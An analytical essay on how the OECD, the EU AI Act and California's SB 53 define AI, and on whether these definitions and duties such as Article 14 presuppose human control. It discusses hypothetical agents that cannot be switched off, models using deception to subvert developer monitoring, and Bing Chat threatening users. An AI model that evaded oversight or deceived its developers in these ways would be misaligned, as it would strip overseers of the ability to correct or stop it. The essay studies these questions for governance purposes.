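The automation scale in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, has a level above full automation for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) dismisses such a system as science fiction. That seems too quick for goals, since the OECD already accepts that systems develop sub-objectives, although a sub-objective that serves the user's goal is still fairly different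 from a new goal.

### Inference and rules that people write

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act treats the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". But it includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge, which people may have written as rules. The European Commission therefore counts early medical expert systems as AI, even though their knowledge came from human experts.

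The European Commission's guidelines leave out a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, worked in much this way, and *What is AI?* uses it as an example of an AI system that reasons. So a machine that OECD authors present as a clear case of AI may not count as an AI system in the EU. In Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), lawyers could find no "obvious underlying logic" in the Commission's examples and thought the guidelines had magnified a contradiction already in the recital.

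### California's SB 53 and other texts

Many other official texts mention autonomy. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* lists the Council of Europe's AI treaty, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese national standard among them. It lists fewer texts that mention adaptiveness, and the Chinese standard is not one of them.

California adopted a similar definition in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text held in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs, again "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition omits adaptiveness. The law's duties apply only to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

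Unlike the OECD and EU definitions, the California law refers directly to models that escape control, but it does so in its definition of risk, not its definition of AI. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things in the incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

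Developers must also report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". They also include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must publish how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight.

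The legislature did not define "control" or "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a model that ignores its developer's instructions but stops when someone switches it off has evaded control under this law.

### A thermostat

An old thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, does not meet the first element of the EU definition of an AI system. That element requires a machine-based system, which the Commission expects to be "computationally driven".

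A digital thermostat meets the definition of an AI system. If it turns on the heating below 19°C without anybody's help, it has autonomy, an objective and an effect on its environment. The OECD's February 2026 working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* uses a thermostat to illustrate autonomy without agency, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, because the device can operate independently but cannot reason about its goals.

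A digital thermostat falls outside the EU definition because it only carries out a rule that people wrote, and recital 12 limits "infers" to exclude such systems. The OECD definition also contains "infers" but has no such exclusion. It may include the thermostat, since a rule to heat the room when it is below 19°C has the same form as the OECD memorandum's rule about red lights, and the memorandum describes the definition as covering systems "from simple to complex". A thermostat that learned a household's habits from data would probably be an AI system under both definitions, but if it only took averages, the Commission would probably exclude it as a simple prediction system.

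### A linear regression

Linear regression fits a straight line to data, for example to predict a flat's rent from its floor area. People choose the form of the equation, and the data determine its numbers. This looks like inference under recital 12, where the term includes the capability to "derive models or algorithms" from data.

The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the ground that these can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out this contradiction in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, and called it bizarre that the Commission treats a method's many years of use as a sign that it is only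 basic processing. Poretschkin adds that regression models do not generally speed up or approximate an optimisation method, so it is unclear what the exclusion covers.

Poretschkin grades systems by how much the data shape them. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, people choose the form of an equation and the data determine its numbers, as in ordinary regression. At level 2, people prepare alternatives, such as which variables to include, and the data determine which are used. At level 3, the data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree. At level 4, which includes deep learning, they also determine the features that the system works with. If the Commission meant to exclude regression, level 1 systems are not AI, level 3 and 4 systems are, and level 2 systems are doubtful cases. If fitting the numbers is enough to derive a model from data, AI begins at level 1.

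The difference matters for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that estimates the probability of an event such as a default. An algorithm chose the variables and the cut-off points, for example between income bands, for one scorecard, which put it at level 3. People made those choices for the other, which left it at level 1.

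The two scorecards reached 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A borrower refused a loan would hardly notice which one the bank had used. Yet the first would count as an AI system on either reading, while the second would count only if "infers" includes fitting numbers.

### A chatbot

A chatbot built on a large language model easily meets the definition. It "infers" because its developers trained it on data, its "implicit" objectives are those it picked up in training, and its output is "content". The Commission mentions GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, as an example. Needing a user to type each message does not remove the chatbot's autonomy. Its weights may stay fixed while people talk to it, but it still meets the definition because a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness and does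 not have to. Nannini and colleagues would also count learning within a conversation and accumulating memories as adaptiveness.

### An agent that nobody can switch off

If Nannini and colleagues are right that AI agents in general meet every element of Article 3(1), the definition would cover even an agent that runs on servers its developer cannot reach and that nobody else can stop. The Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, likewise considers the Act's definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not capture what agents do autonomously. The words "such as" probably resolve this concern, because they leave the definition's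 list of outputs open. In any case, an agent that makes a payment or deletes a file has made a decision that influences a virtual environment.

The missing off switch does not affect whether the agent meets the definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" includes systems that work with no human intervention, and no other element of the definition depends on whether people can stop the system. "Designed to operate" requires only that the designers meant the system to work with some independence, so it does not exclude an agent that they meant to be stoppable but that cannot be stopped. The Act's definition of a recall mentions disabling a system, but it covers any measure "aiming to achieve" this, so a failed attempt would still be a recall.

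The OECD's account of autonomy fits the case less well. It describes a system that learns or acts without human involvement "following the delegation of autonomy", but nobody delegated to this agent the power to keep running against its developer's wishes. The agent is still an AI system, because people delegated some autonomy to it at the start.

The OECD's 2026 working paper on agents comes closer to addressing whether people can turn a system off. According to PPC Land, it distinguishes systems that only recommend, systems that act once a human approves, systems that act unless a human stops them, and systems that act entirely on their own. But this too describes how people normally work with a system. An operator might leave an agent in the last category alone for months and still be able to turn it off.

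California's definition of an AI model would cover the agent's model for the same reasons, and "evading the control" would describe the agent's conduct. But if the agent kept running without causing harm, its developer would have no incident to report unless the agent had used the kind of deception the law describes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, being unable to shut the agent down would be loss of control even if it caused no harm.

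## Whether those definitions presuppose control

The EU definition covers even an agent that nobody can switch off. Critics can accept this and still object that rules for such an agent assume that somebody can keep it safe. Their argument has three premises:

1. A legal definition serves rules that tell someone what to do with the thing it defines.
2. A duty to keep a thing safe supposes that someone can keep it safe.
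3. For some AI systems, nobody can.

They conclude that the definition rests on a false assumption about those systems.

Yampolskiy has collected many statements that support the last premise. One is that "no physical interlock or other safety mechanism can be devised to restrain AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Many of these statements are opinions about superintelligence, not about the systems now on sale. Even if some systems cannot be kept safe, the critics' conclusion follows only if the other two premises are also true and a definition takes on the assumptions of the rules that use it.

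### The negation test

In linguistics, a sentence presupposes something if both the sentence and its denial take that thing for granted. "Maria has stopped smoking" presupposes that Maria used to smoke, because "Maria has not stopped smoking" suggests it too. "Maria owns a red car" only implies that she owns a car, because "Maria does not own a red car" could be true even if she has no car. The test isn't perfect, because a speaker can add "she never smoked in the first place" to the denial and cancel the presupposition, but it shows what a reader will normally assume.

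A definition sets out when something counts as an AI system, so we can apply the test to the sentence "This program is an AI system". Its denial is true of a calculator, whether or not anyone controls the calculator. The original sentence doesn't imply control either, as the agent without an off switch shows. The EU definition requires that a system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which implies that the system had a designer. But it doesn't presuppose one, because the denial can be true of something nobody designed, such as a pebble.

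The OECD's 2019 wording came closer to presupposing control. If someone denies that a system makes decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a reader may still suppose that people gave it some objectives. But the wording presupposed only that people had set the goals, not that they could make the system pursue them. The OECD has since dropped this wording.

Texts about losing control do presuppose control. "The company lost control of the model" and "The company did not lose control of the model" both suggest that the company previously had control. California's phrase about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" has the same implication. So the lawmakers who refer most openly to uncontrolled AI are also the ones whose wording presupposes control. Their wording presupposes only that somebody had some control earlier, not that control is permanent, since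 a duty to report a loss of control would be pointless if control could never end.

Strictly, even a duty does not presuppose that anyone can perform it, although this is less obvious. "The provider must fit a stop button" seems to assume that a stop button would work. But that assumption does not survive denial, because "The provider need not fit a stop button" could be true precisely because no button would work. The critics are relying on a looser principle that philosophers state as "ought implies can", under which it makes no sense to demand the impossible. This principle is reasonable and is enough for their second premise, but it concerns what would be sensible to require, not what the words mean.

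### Making, intending, commanding and stopping

A text may assume that people made a system, that they intended it to do something, that they can command it, or that they can stop it. These assumptions are easy to confuse because they are usually true together, but one can be true without another. Someone who starts a rumour can't stop it from spreading. A breeder may intend a dog to herd sheep and find that it ignores her. The captain of a supertanker can steer it but needs several kilometres to stop. The owner of a radio with a broken dial can't choose the station but can unplug it.

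People often infer that we can control what we make, because makers usually understand what they have made. In *The Illusion of Control*, the sociologist Nowotny (2023) recalls the eighteenth-century thinker Giambattista Vico's claim that we understand only what we make, and asks what happens if we no longer understand what we make. Vico's claim, in this form, would not justify the inference, because it could be true even if we failed to understand much of what we make, as seems to be the case with a trained model.

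The official texts differ in which of these things they assume:

| Text | People made the system | People intended something | People can command it | People can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition, 2019 | Yes | Yes, its objectives | No | No |
| EU definition, Article 3(1) | Yes | Yes, some independence from people | No | No |
| EU oversight duty, Article 14 | Yes | Yes, a use for the system | Partly, since people can override its output | Yes |
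| California's duty to report loss of control | Yes | No | Yes, at some earlier time and to some degree | Perhaps, at some earlier time |

The last row is uncertain because California did not define control.

The power to stop a system may be worth having even if people cannot command it. Voters cannot dictate a minister's daily decisions, and most could not follow them in detail, but they can remove the government. Innerarity (2022), in *Controlling the desire for control*, compares distrust of complicated technology to distrust of politicians. He considers it reasonable to want control over both, but asks what kind of control would preserve the benefits people wanted from them.

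### The same definition under different rules

The first premise, that a legal definition serves rules about the thing it defines, is hard to deny. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) calls the definition in Article 3(1) "the entry point for most obligations" in the AI Act. Few companies would care whether their software counted as an AI system if no legal obligations depended on it.

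However, the same definition applies to obligations that assume different things. Under Article 4, companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, which they can do whether or not anyone controls the systems. Article 5 bans some practices. Only the rules for high-risk systems include a general duty of human oversight. If the EU repealed that duty, the definition would still cover the same systems. The EU could also use the same definition to ban every AI system that could copy itself to other computers. So the definition does not take on the assumptions of any one rule, and the critics' argument fails at this step.

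The drafters probably chose their definition at least partly with the oversight duty in mind. *The EU's artificial intelligence act, reviewed*, a philosopher's reading of the Act in the European Review of Books, observes that the Act sorts risks by the harm they might do to people's health, safety or rights, and does not treat AI as an existential threat. This suggests that the drafters were thinking mostly of products that companies can test, correct and withdraw. But their expectations about AI could be wrong without making the definition false.

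The critics have a better case against some of the Act's other definitions, because these rely on what the provider intends. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Act's definition of a "safety component" in July 2026. A part of a product now has a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to health, safety or property, and the provider decides that purpose. The intended purpose is a poor guide to what an agent that chooses its own means will do. The lawmakers seem to have recognised this problem, because a part also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

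### Article 14 and its stop button

Of all the rules in the Act, Article 14 comes closest to what the critics describe. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or that serve as safety components in medical devices. Providers must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

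- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

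When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this check for police and border authorities.

This is much less than full control. A person must be able to reject what the system does and stop it, but she need not be able to make it do what she wants. Oversight need only "prevent or minimise" risks, and its strictness depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers must build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible".

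That last phrase probably doesn't excuse a provider who says that no stop button is feasible. Such a provider must still identify measures that the deployer can take, and the basic duty to make the system overseeable has no exception for feasibility. So if nobody can effectively oversee a system, the provider may not sell it in the EU for a high-risk use. Read this way, Article 14 sets a condition for selling a system and does not assume that every system can meet it.

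Still, the lawmakers must have expected that most providers could meet the condition, or they would knowingly have banned much of the market. This expectation might be wrong for agents. An agent interrupted halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may not be in a safe state, and a supervisor can't reverse an email that a customer has already read.

Governments can also decide not to require human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts two US departments. In 2012 the Department of Defense required autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Transportation's later guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed that human control was necessary. Each department made a policy choice about a particular use. However, the transport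 officials dropped only the need for a human driver, and a manufacturer could still recall a faulty car.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

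Some systems may never have to comply. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system with no stop button in 2028 if the design was already on the market in November 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission can also limit the oversight duty and others for products where sectoral safety law protects people at least as well. Machinery has moved to its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements there by August 2028.

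The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready, and does not mention any doubt that people can oversee AI. But the nature of AI may be part of the reason the standards are late. A contributor to the Institute for the Future of Work's blog, who has first-hand knowledge of the standards work, reports that it is hard to write clear guidelines for systems that behave autonomously, and calls their unpredictability "the bane of regulatory processes". If so, Article 14 does not yet apply partly because experts have not agreed on what would count as complying. This gives the critics some support, though committees also miss deadlines for reasons unrelated to AI.

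The Omnibus also contains evidence against them. Its introductory paragraphs list "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks "inherent to AI systems" that the high-risk requirements are meant to address. The Omnibus therefore does not assume that providers can predict everything their systems do.

### Laws for things that nobody can keep safe

Lawmakers can regulate something without assuming that anyone can keep it safe. They can ban it, license it, or make its owner pay for any harm it causes.

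Under strict liability, a person pays for harm even if she took every reasonable precaution. Many legal systems apply this rule to people who keep tigers. The rule does not presuppose that keepers can control their tigers, and anyone who doubts that she can control one has a good reason not to keep it. *Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, by Grumbach, Resta and Torlone, includes strict liability among the ways a country might deal with AI, although its version would require a victim to point to a defect, such as biased training data. Strict liability works only if victims can find whoever is responsible and that party can pay. A company worth $1 billion, for example, has no more to lose from causing $100 billion of damage than from causing $2 billion.

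Under a licensing system, such as those for nuclear power stations and new medicines, nobody may carry out an activity until a regulator accepts that it is safe enough. If no applicant can show that it is, the system amounts to a ban, and the regulator has not assumed anything false.

The Digital Omnibus added a ban of this kind to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system made for this purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them and to correct misuse. A provider that cannot control this output adequately must therefore keep the system off the market.

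Under the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so they need not be perfect. The European Union also mentions providers "retaining effective control" of their systems, for instance by offering them through a website, and adds that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released a system, including as open source. So the lawmakers knew that some providers give up control when they publish a system, and they wrote the ban to cover these providers too.

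Each of these laws does assume that people can choose not to build, sell or use a system, but practically every law assumes this kind of control over human conduct. That control can still fail. Grumbach and colleagues point out that it is harder to check whether countries obey limits on AI than limits on tangible technologies. A ban also comes too late if an agent is already running and nobody can stop it, but no other legal rule or definition of AI would stop that agent either.

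### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, defines a kind of AI in order to prohibit it. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, without mentioning control. Control appears only as a condition for ending the prohibition. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

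Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. They could sign without agreeing on whether control is possible, because the statement does not assume an answer. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes two signatories with different views. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that superintelligence would by definition be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". If he is right, nobody could ever meet the condition and the prohibition would be permanent.

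The statement is only a petition, and it does not explain what "controllably" means. Scientists might agree that developers could shut a system down but disagree about whether that was enough to make it controllable. Still, the statement shows that people can define a kind of AI in order to govern it without believing that anyone can control it.

### Illusions of control

Bryson (2025), who advised on the AI Act from its earliest stages, calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation*. Several critics think such confidence in regulation is misplaced, for reasons that go beyond the wording of definitions.

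Nowotny's reason is that people have too narrow an idea of what they need to control. In *AI and the illusion of control* (2024), she describes how the control of technology has widened since industrialisation. At first it meant that a machine worked. Later, at least in highly developed countries, people also expected it to cover the health and safety of workers, and then the natural environment. She argues that the illusion sets in when the heads of large companies deny that control of AI must also cover its effects on people's cognitive and mental abilities. A company could meet every requirement of Article 14 and still leave its users less able to think for themselves.

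She wants control to cover even unforeseeable consequences. A company cannot guard in advance against effects that nobody can foresee, but it could watch for them and respond when they appear. Her complaint is therefore more that companies have stopped too soon than that control is impossible, and stricter laws could address part of it.

IWM, a research institute in Vienna, summarises a paradox from her work that is harder to answer. People use AI to gain control over an uncertain future, but its predictions can lead them to act as it predicts and so reduce their influence over that future. This could weaken human oversight too. A supervisor who has learned to see applicants as the system scores them is unlikely to override its scores, even though she has the power to. Article 14 requires only that the provider enable her to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness may not be enough.

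Grumbach and colleagues argue more broadly that controlling AI through a set of regulations is an illusion, and write of a "utopia of control". They believe that countries choose how to regulate mainly for historical and cultural reasons, and less because the methods work. Military competition drives development, and states have no treaties on AI like those on nuclear weapons. A bomb does not decide to explode, but they think nobody can rule out that an autonomous system might do something comparable.

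The paper mostly concerns whether states will restrain one another, and its evidence that a system might act by itself is thin. One section consists largely of ChatGPT's answer to a question about how an AI could take control of humanity. The paper also suggests non-proliferation, in which the leading powers would keep advanced AI from spreading. That would also be a form of control, and probably harder to achieve than a stop button.

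Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for forty years, rejects the idea that people ever had control. In *Are We Losing Control?* he criticises what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down design. He sees engineers as a source of mutations in an evolutionary process, in which existing tools shape most of what they build, and users and their culture determine what survives. He cites the philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea fashions the fishing boats of Brittany, because boatbuilders copy only the boats that come back.

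Lee argues that people can't lose control because they don't have it now. He concludes that laws aimed only at the makers of technology will disappoint. Privacy laws, he says, have produced legal small print and annoying pop-ups but little privacy, partly because many users give their data away even after a warning. He thinks governments can only nudge the process, for instance by educating the public as well as regulating companies. He also doubts that a human in the loop helps much, since AI systems are good at influencing human decisions.

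This last remark relies on the presupposition in "lose", but it concerns a different kind of control from the one Article 14 requires. Lee asks whether anybody steers the development of technology as a whole. An engineer may have no say in how social media evolves and still be able to shut down her own server. Lee's remark that gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker also describes control in Chin and colleagues' sense. He does identify a weakness in the AI Act, which places most of its duties on providers, as if their design decisions largely settled what happens. The Act makes some allowance for this, since deployers also have duties and providers must monitor their high-risk systems after sale.

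### The psychological words in the AI Act

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, look for false assumptions in single words. They argue that writers on AI governance borrow terms such as "learning", "trust" and "understanding" from psychology, where these terms describe a continuous person with an inner life. They begin with Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023 and that soon professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft explained that long conversations could make the model "confused", and limited the length of conversations. Lasser-Chere and her co-authors think the word encouraged Microsoft to manage a confused person instead of a statistical system whose outputs had drifted. They admit that they cannot show other words would have led to other decisions, and that the limit was defensible anyway.

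Lasser-Chere and colleagues then examine the AI Act using six questions, one of which is whether a text treats consistent behaviour as a sign of good character. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. They object that a system that performs consistently under familiar conditions can be consistently wrong under new ones. Article 14 requires overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Lasser-Chere and colleagues interpret this as modelling oversight on one mind's understanding of another. They expect that if a deployer claims to understand a system and then misuses it, people will blame her lack of vigilance and overlook the missing safeguards.

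This reading of Article 14 seems too strong. The article calls for overseers to understand what a system can and cannot do, which doesn't require knowing how it works, just as a driver can know her car's braking distance without understanding the brakes. But overseers may not be able to gain even this understanding if the developers have not found the system's limits themselves.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues do not think that control is impossible, so their audit gives the critics only limited support. They object that the Act's vocabulary directs attention to the wrong methods of control. They want companies to keep a fixed version of a model in use, watch for changes in its outputs and be able to return to an earlier version. They also favour strict liability, and compare AI agents to nineteenth-century corporations. Courts could not find a guilty mind in a company, so they developed ways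 to hold it responsible without one.

### Human choices behind "uncontrollable" AI

Other writers think that the critics have the danger backwards. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, argue that sensational talk of AI beyond human control makes it harder to discuss how to govern it. They sort views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it carries values:

| | AI is value-free | AI carries values |
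|---|---|---|
| People can control AI | Instrumentalism: AI is a neutral tool. | Critical theory: AI reflects the interests of those who shape it. |
| People cannot control AI | Determinism: AI develops by its own logic. | Substantialism: AI imposes its own values on society. |

Hipólito and Podosky, who defend critical theory, accept that AI may raise existential concerns, but trace these to powerful organisations whose motives may not match the public interest. They think AI seems out of control because most people have no part in the decisions of those who do control it. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that common narratives about AI have material consequences because they limit what people think they can negotiate.

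This usefully corrects the claim that nobody controls AI. A company that blames its agent for deleting a database chose to give the agent access to it. Lasser-Chere and colleagues start from quite different premises but similarly warn that describing agents as if they had intentions lets organisations shift responsibility away from the people who deploy the agents.

But Hipólito and Podosky's argument does not show that people can stop every system they build. A company could choose, for profit, to release an agent that it cannot later direct or shut down. The release would be a decision made by people with power, as Hipólito and Podosky say, but the agent would still be out of control. Their argument gives lawmakers a good reason to regulate that decision, and lawmakers can do so without assuming that anyone will be able to control the agent later.

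## Foreseeing what a system will do

Lawmakers can regulate a company's decision to release an agent, but the company can only decide sensibly if it has some idea of what the agent will do. Critics often argue that AI systems are too unpredictable for this. But a system can be unpredictable in several ways, and some matter much more than others.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon. She could try to predict each action, such as which websites the agent will open and in what order. She could predict only the outcome, that she will get a ticket to Lisbon. Or she could bound how often something goes wrong, for example by establishing that the agent picks the wrong date in at most one booking in a thousand. People who hire a human travel agent rely on the outcome and the failure rate, and rarely think about each action.

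### Deep Blue's next move

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. In his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions herself, and so would be as smart as it is. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions.

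Yampolskiy's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, whose engineers did not know which move it would choose each turn. If they could have worked out its moves in their heads, they could have beaten the world champion without it. According to Yampolskiy, they could predict only that it would try to win.

The proof applies to someone who predicts by thinking as well as the system does, but there are other ways to predict. An engineer could run a second copy of Deep Blue on the same position and read off its move without becoming any better at chess. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, but that still allows prediction by running them. Running a copy is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the copy would need the same web pages and user replies.

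The proof also shows only that we can't predict every decision, but some may still be predictable. For example, even a beginner can often predict that a grandmaster who has just lost her queen in an exchange will recapture.

However, a system does not have to be smarter than people to surprise them. According to a passage Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, a website on AI alignment, a less competent system might search parts of a problem that people find hard to explore. Unpredictability is therefore relevant to present-day agents, although the proof concerns only superintelligence. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. By that rule, a beginner should never surprise a grandmaster at chess, which seems doubtful.

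### Predicting the outcome

A chess player who faces a much stronger opponent is more confident that she will lose, even though she is less sure what moves will be played. Some writers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. Yampolskiy accepts that this happens and compares it to predicting a physical process without knowing what each atom does.

Outcomes are easier to predict in chess than in most of an agent's work, partly because engineers wrote Deep Blue's goal themselves. With a trained model, as the OECD memorandum acknowledges, the engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the data. A chess program can also only move pieces, whereas an agent that has to raise a shop's sales could lower prices or write fake reviews. A prediction that sales would rise would be correct in both cases. Yampolskiy argues more generally that most paths to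 any desirable state of the world are unsafe.

Even in chess, Deep Blue's engineers could only say that it would probably win. It lost its first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996 and one game of the match it won in 1997.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this does not follow from unpredictability alone. Someone who can't predict the roll of an ordinary die still knows that it won't come up seven. Similarly, a developer may be able to rule out some harms by limiting what a system can do, without knowing what it will do within those limits.

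How well people can foresee what a system will do depends on how well they understand the setting it acts in. Yampolskiy reports the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists know the rules of chemistry very well. He also reports the opposite argument, that people in the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth century, because they could not have imagined most of what it could do. The second argument probably applies better to computer networks, which contain many undiscovered flaws.

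### What a clean test establishes

Yampolskiy does not deny that people can do better than chance with statistics, and statistics are what a developer gets from testing. Suppose that a developer tests an agent n times, that the tests are independent, and that the agent never fails. If it fails with probability p on each test, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

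(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or about 300 failures in a million uses. An agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. At 700 million conversations a week, a failure rate equal to the bound would mean 210,000 failures a week. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 475 in a million.

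The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that people disagree about the probability of an event that has not happened. A frequentist, who takes probability from observed frequencies, may put it at zero. A Bayesian, who starts with a prior belief and revises it, may still give the event some probability. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a Bayesian who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would expect about 100 failures in a million uses. The same tests therefore support a figure of 0, 100 or 300 failures per million uses, depending on whether one uses the observed frequency, the Bayesian estimate or the upper bound.

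Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever figure suits them. A company that treats failures it has not seen as impossible has a reason to collect less data. A regulator could remove this incentive by asking for the upper bound, because a company can lower it only by testing more.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations in 100 wordings each, and the wording never affects the result, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests. The bound is then about 3%, a hundred times higher.

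It also depends on the tests resembling actual use. Suppose 1% of users do something that no test covered. The tests provide no evidence about how the agent will perform for those users, and it might fail them every time. The overall bound would then rise from 300 failures in a million uses to about 10,300. Malicious users make this worse because they search for cases where the system fails.

Even an accurate rate can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of such days or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. Similarly, an AI system may be very unlikely to cause harm in one conversation but almost certain to cause some harm over a year. An agent's error rate per step also differs from its error rate per task. If each step has a 0.03% chance of error, independently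 of the others, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 26% chance of at least one error.

### Forecasts and surprises

In 2025 and 2026, forecasters predicted AI systems' capabilities more successfully than their particular behaviour. Anyone who extended METR's earlier measurements would have expected agents to complete longer tasks, and they did. The size of the improvement was harder to predict. At the doubling time Faisal reported, the length of task the best model could finish should have grown by a little over half in the ten weeks between METR's two measurements in early 2026. It more than doubled, though METR's margin of error was wide.

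A forecast of a system's capability is not enough to predict which mistakes it will make. For example, models that researchers trained to sound warmer made more errors, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

### What EU law requires providers to foresee

The AI Act does not require anyone to predict a system's individual actions. Article 3(2), in the text on the European Commission's website, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A provider can estimate both without knowing the exact steps that would lead to the harm, just as an insurer can price fire insurance without knowing which house will burn.

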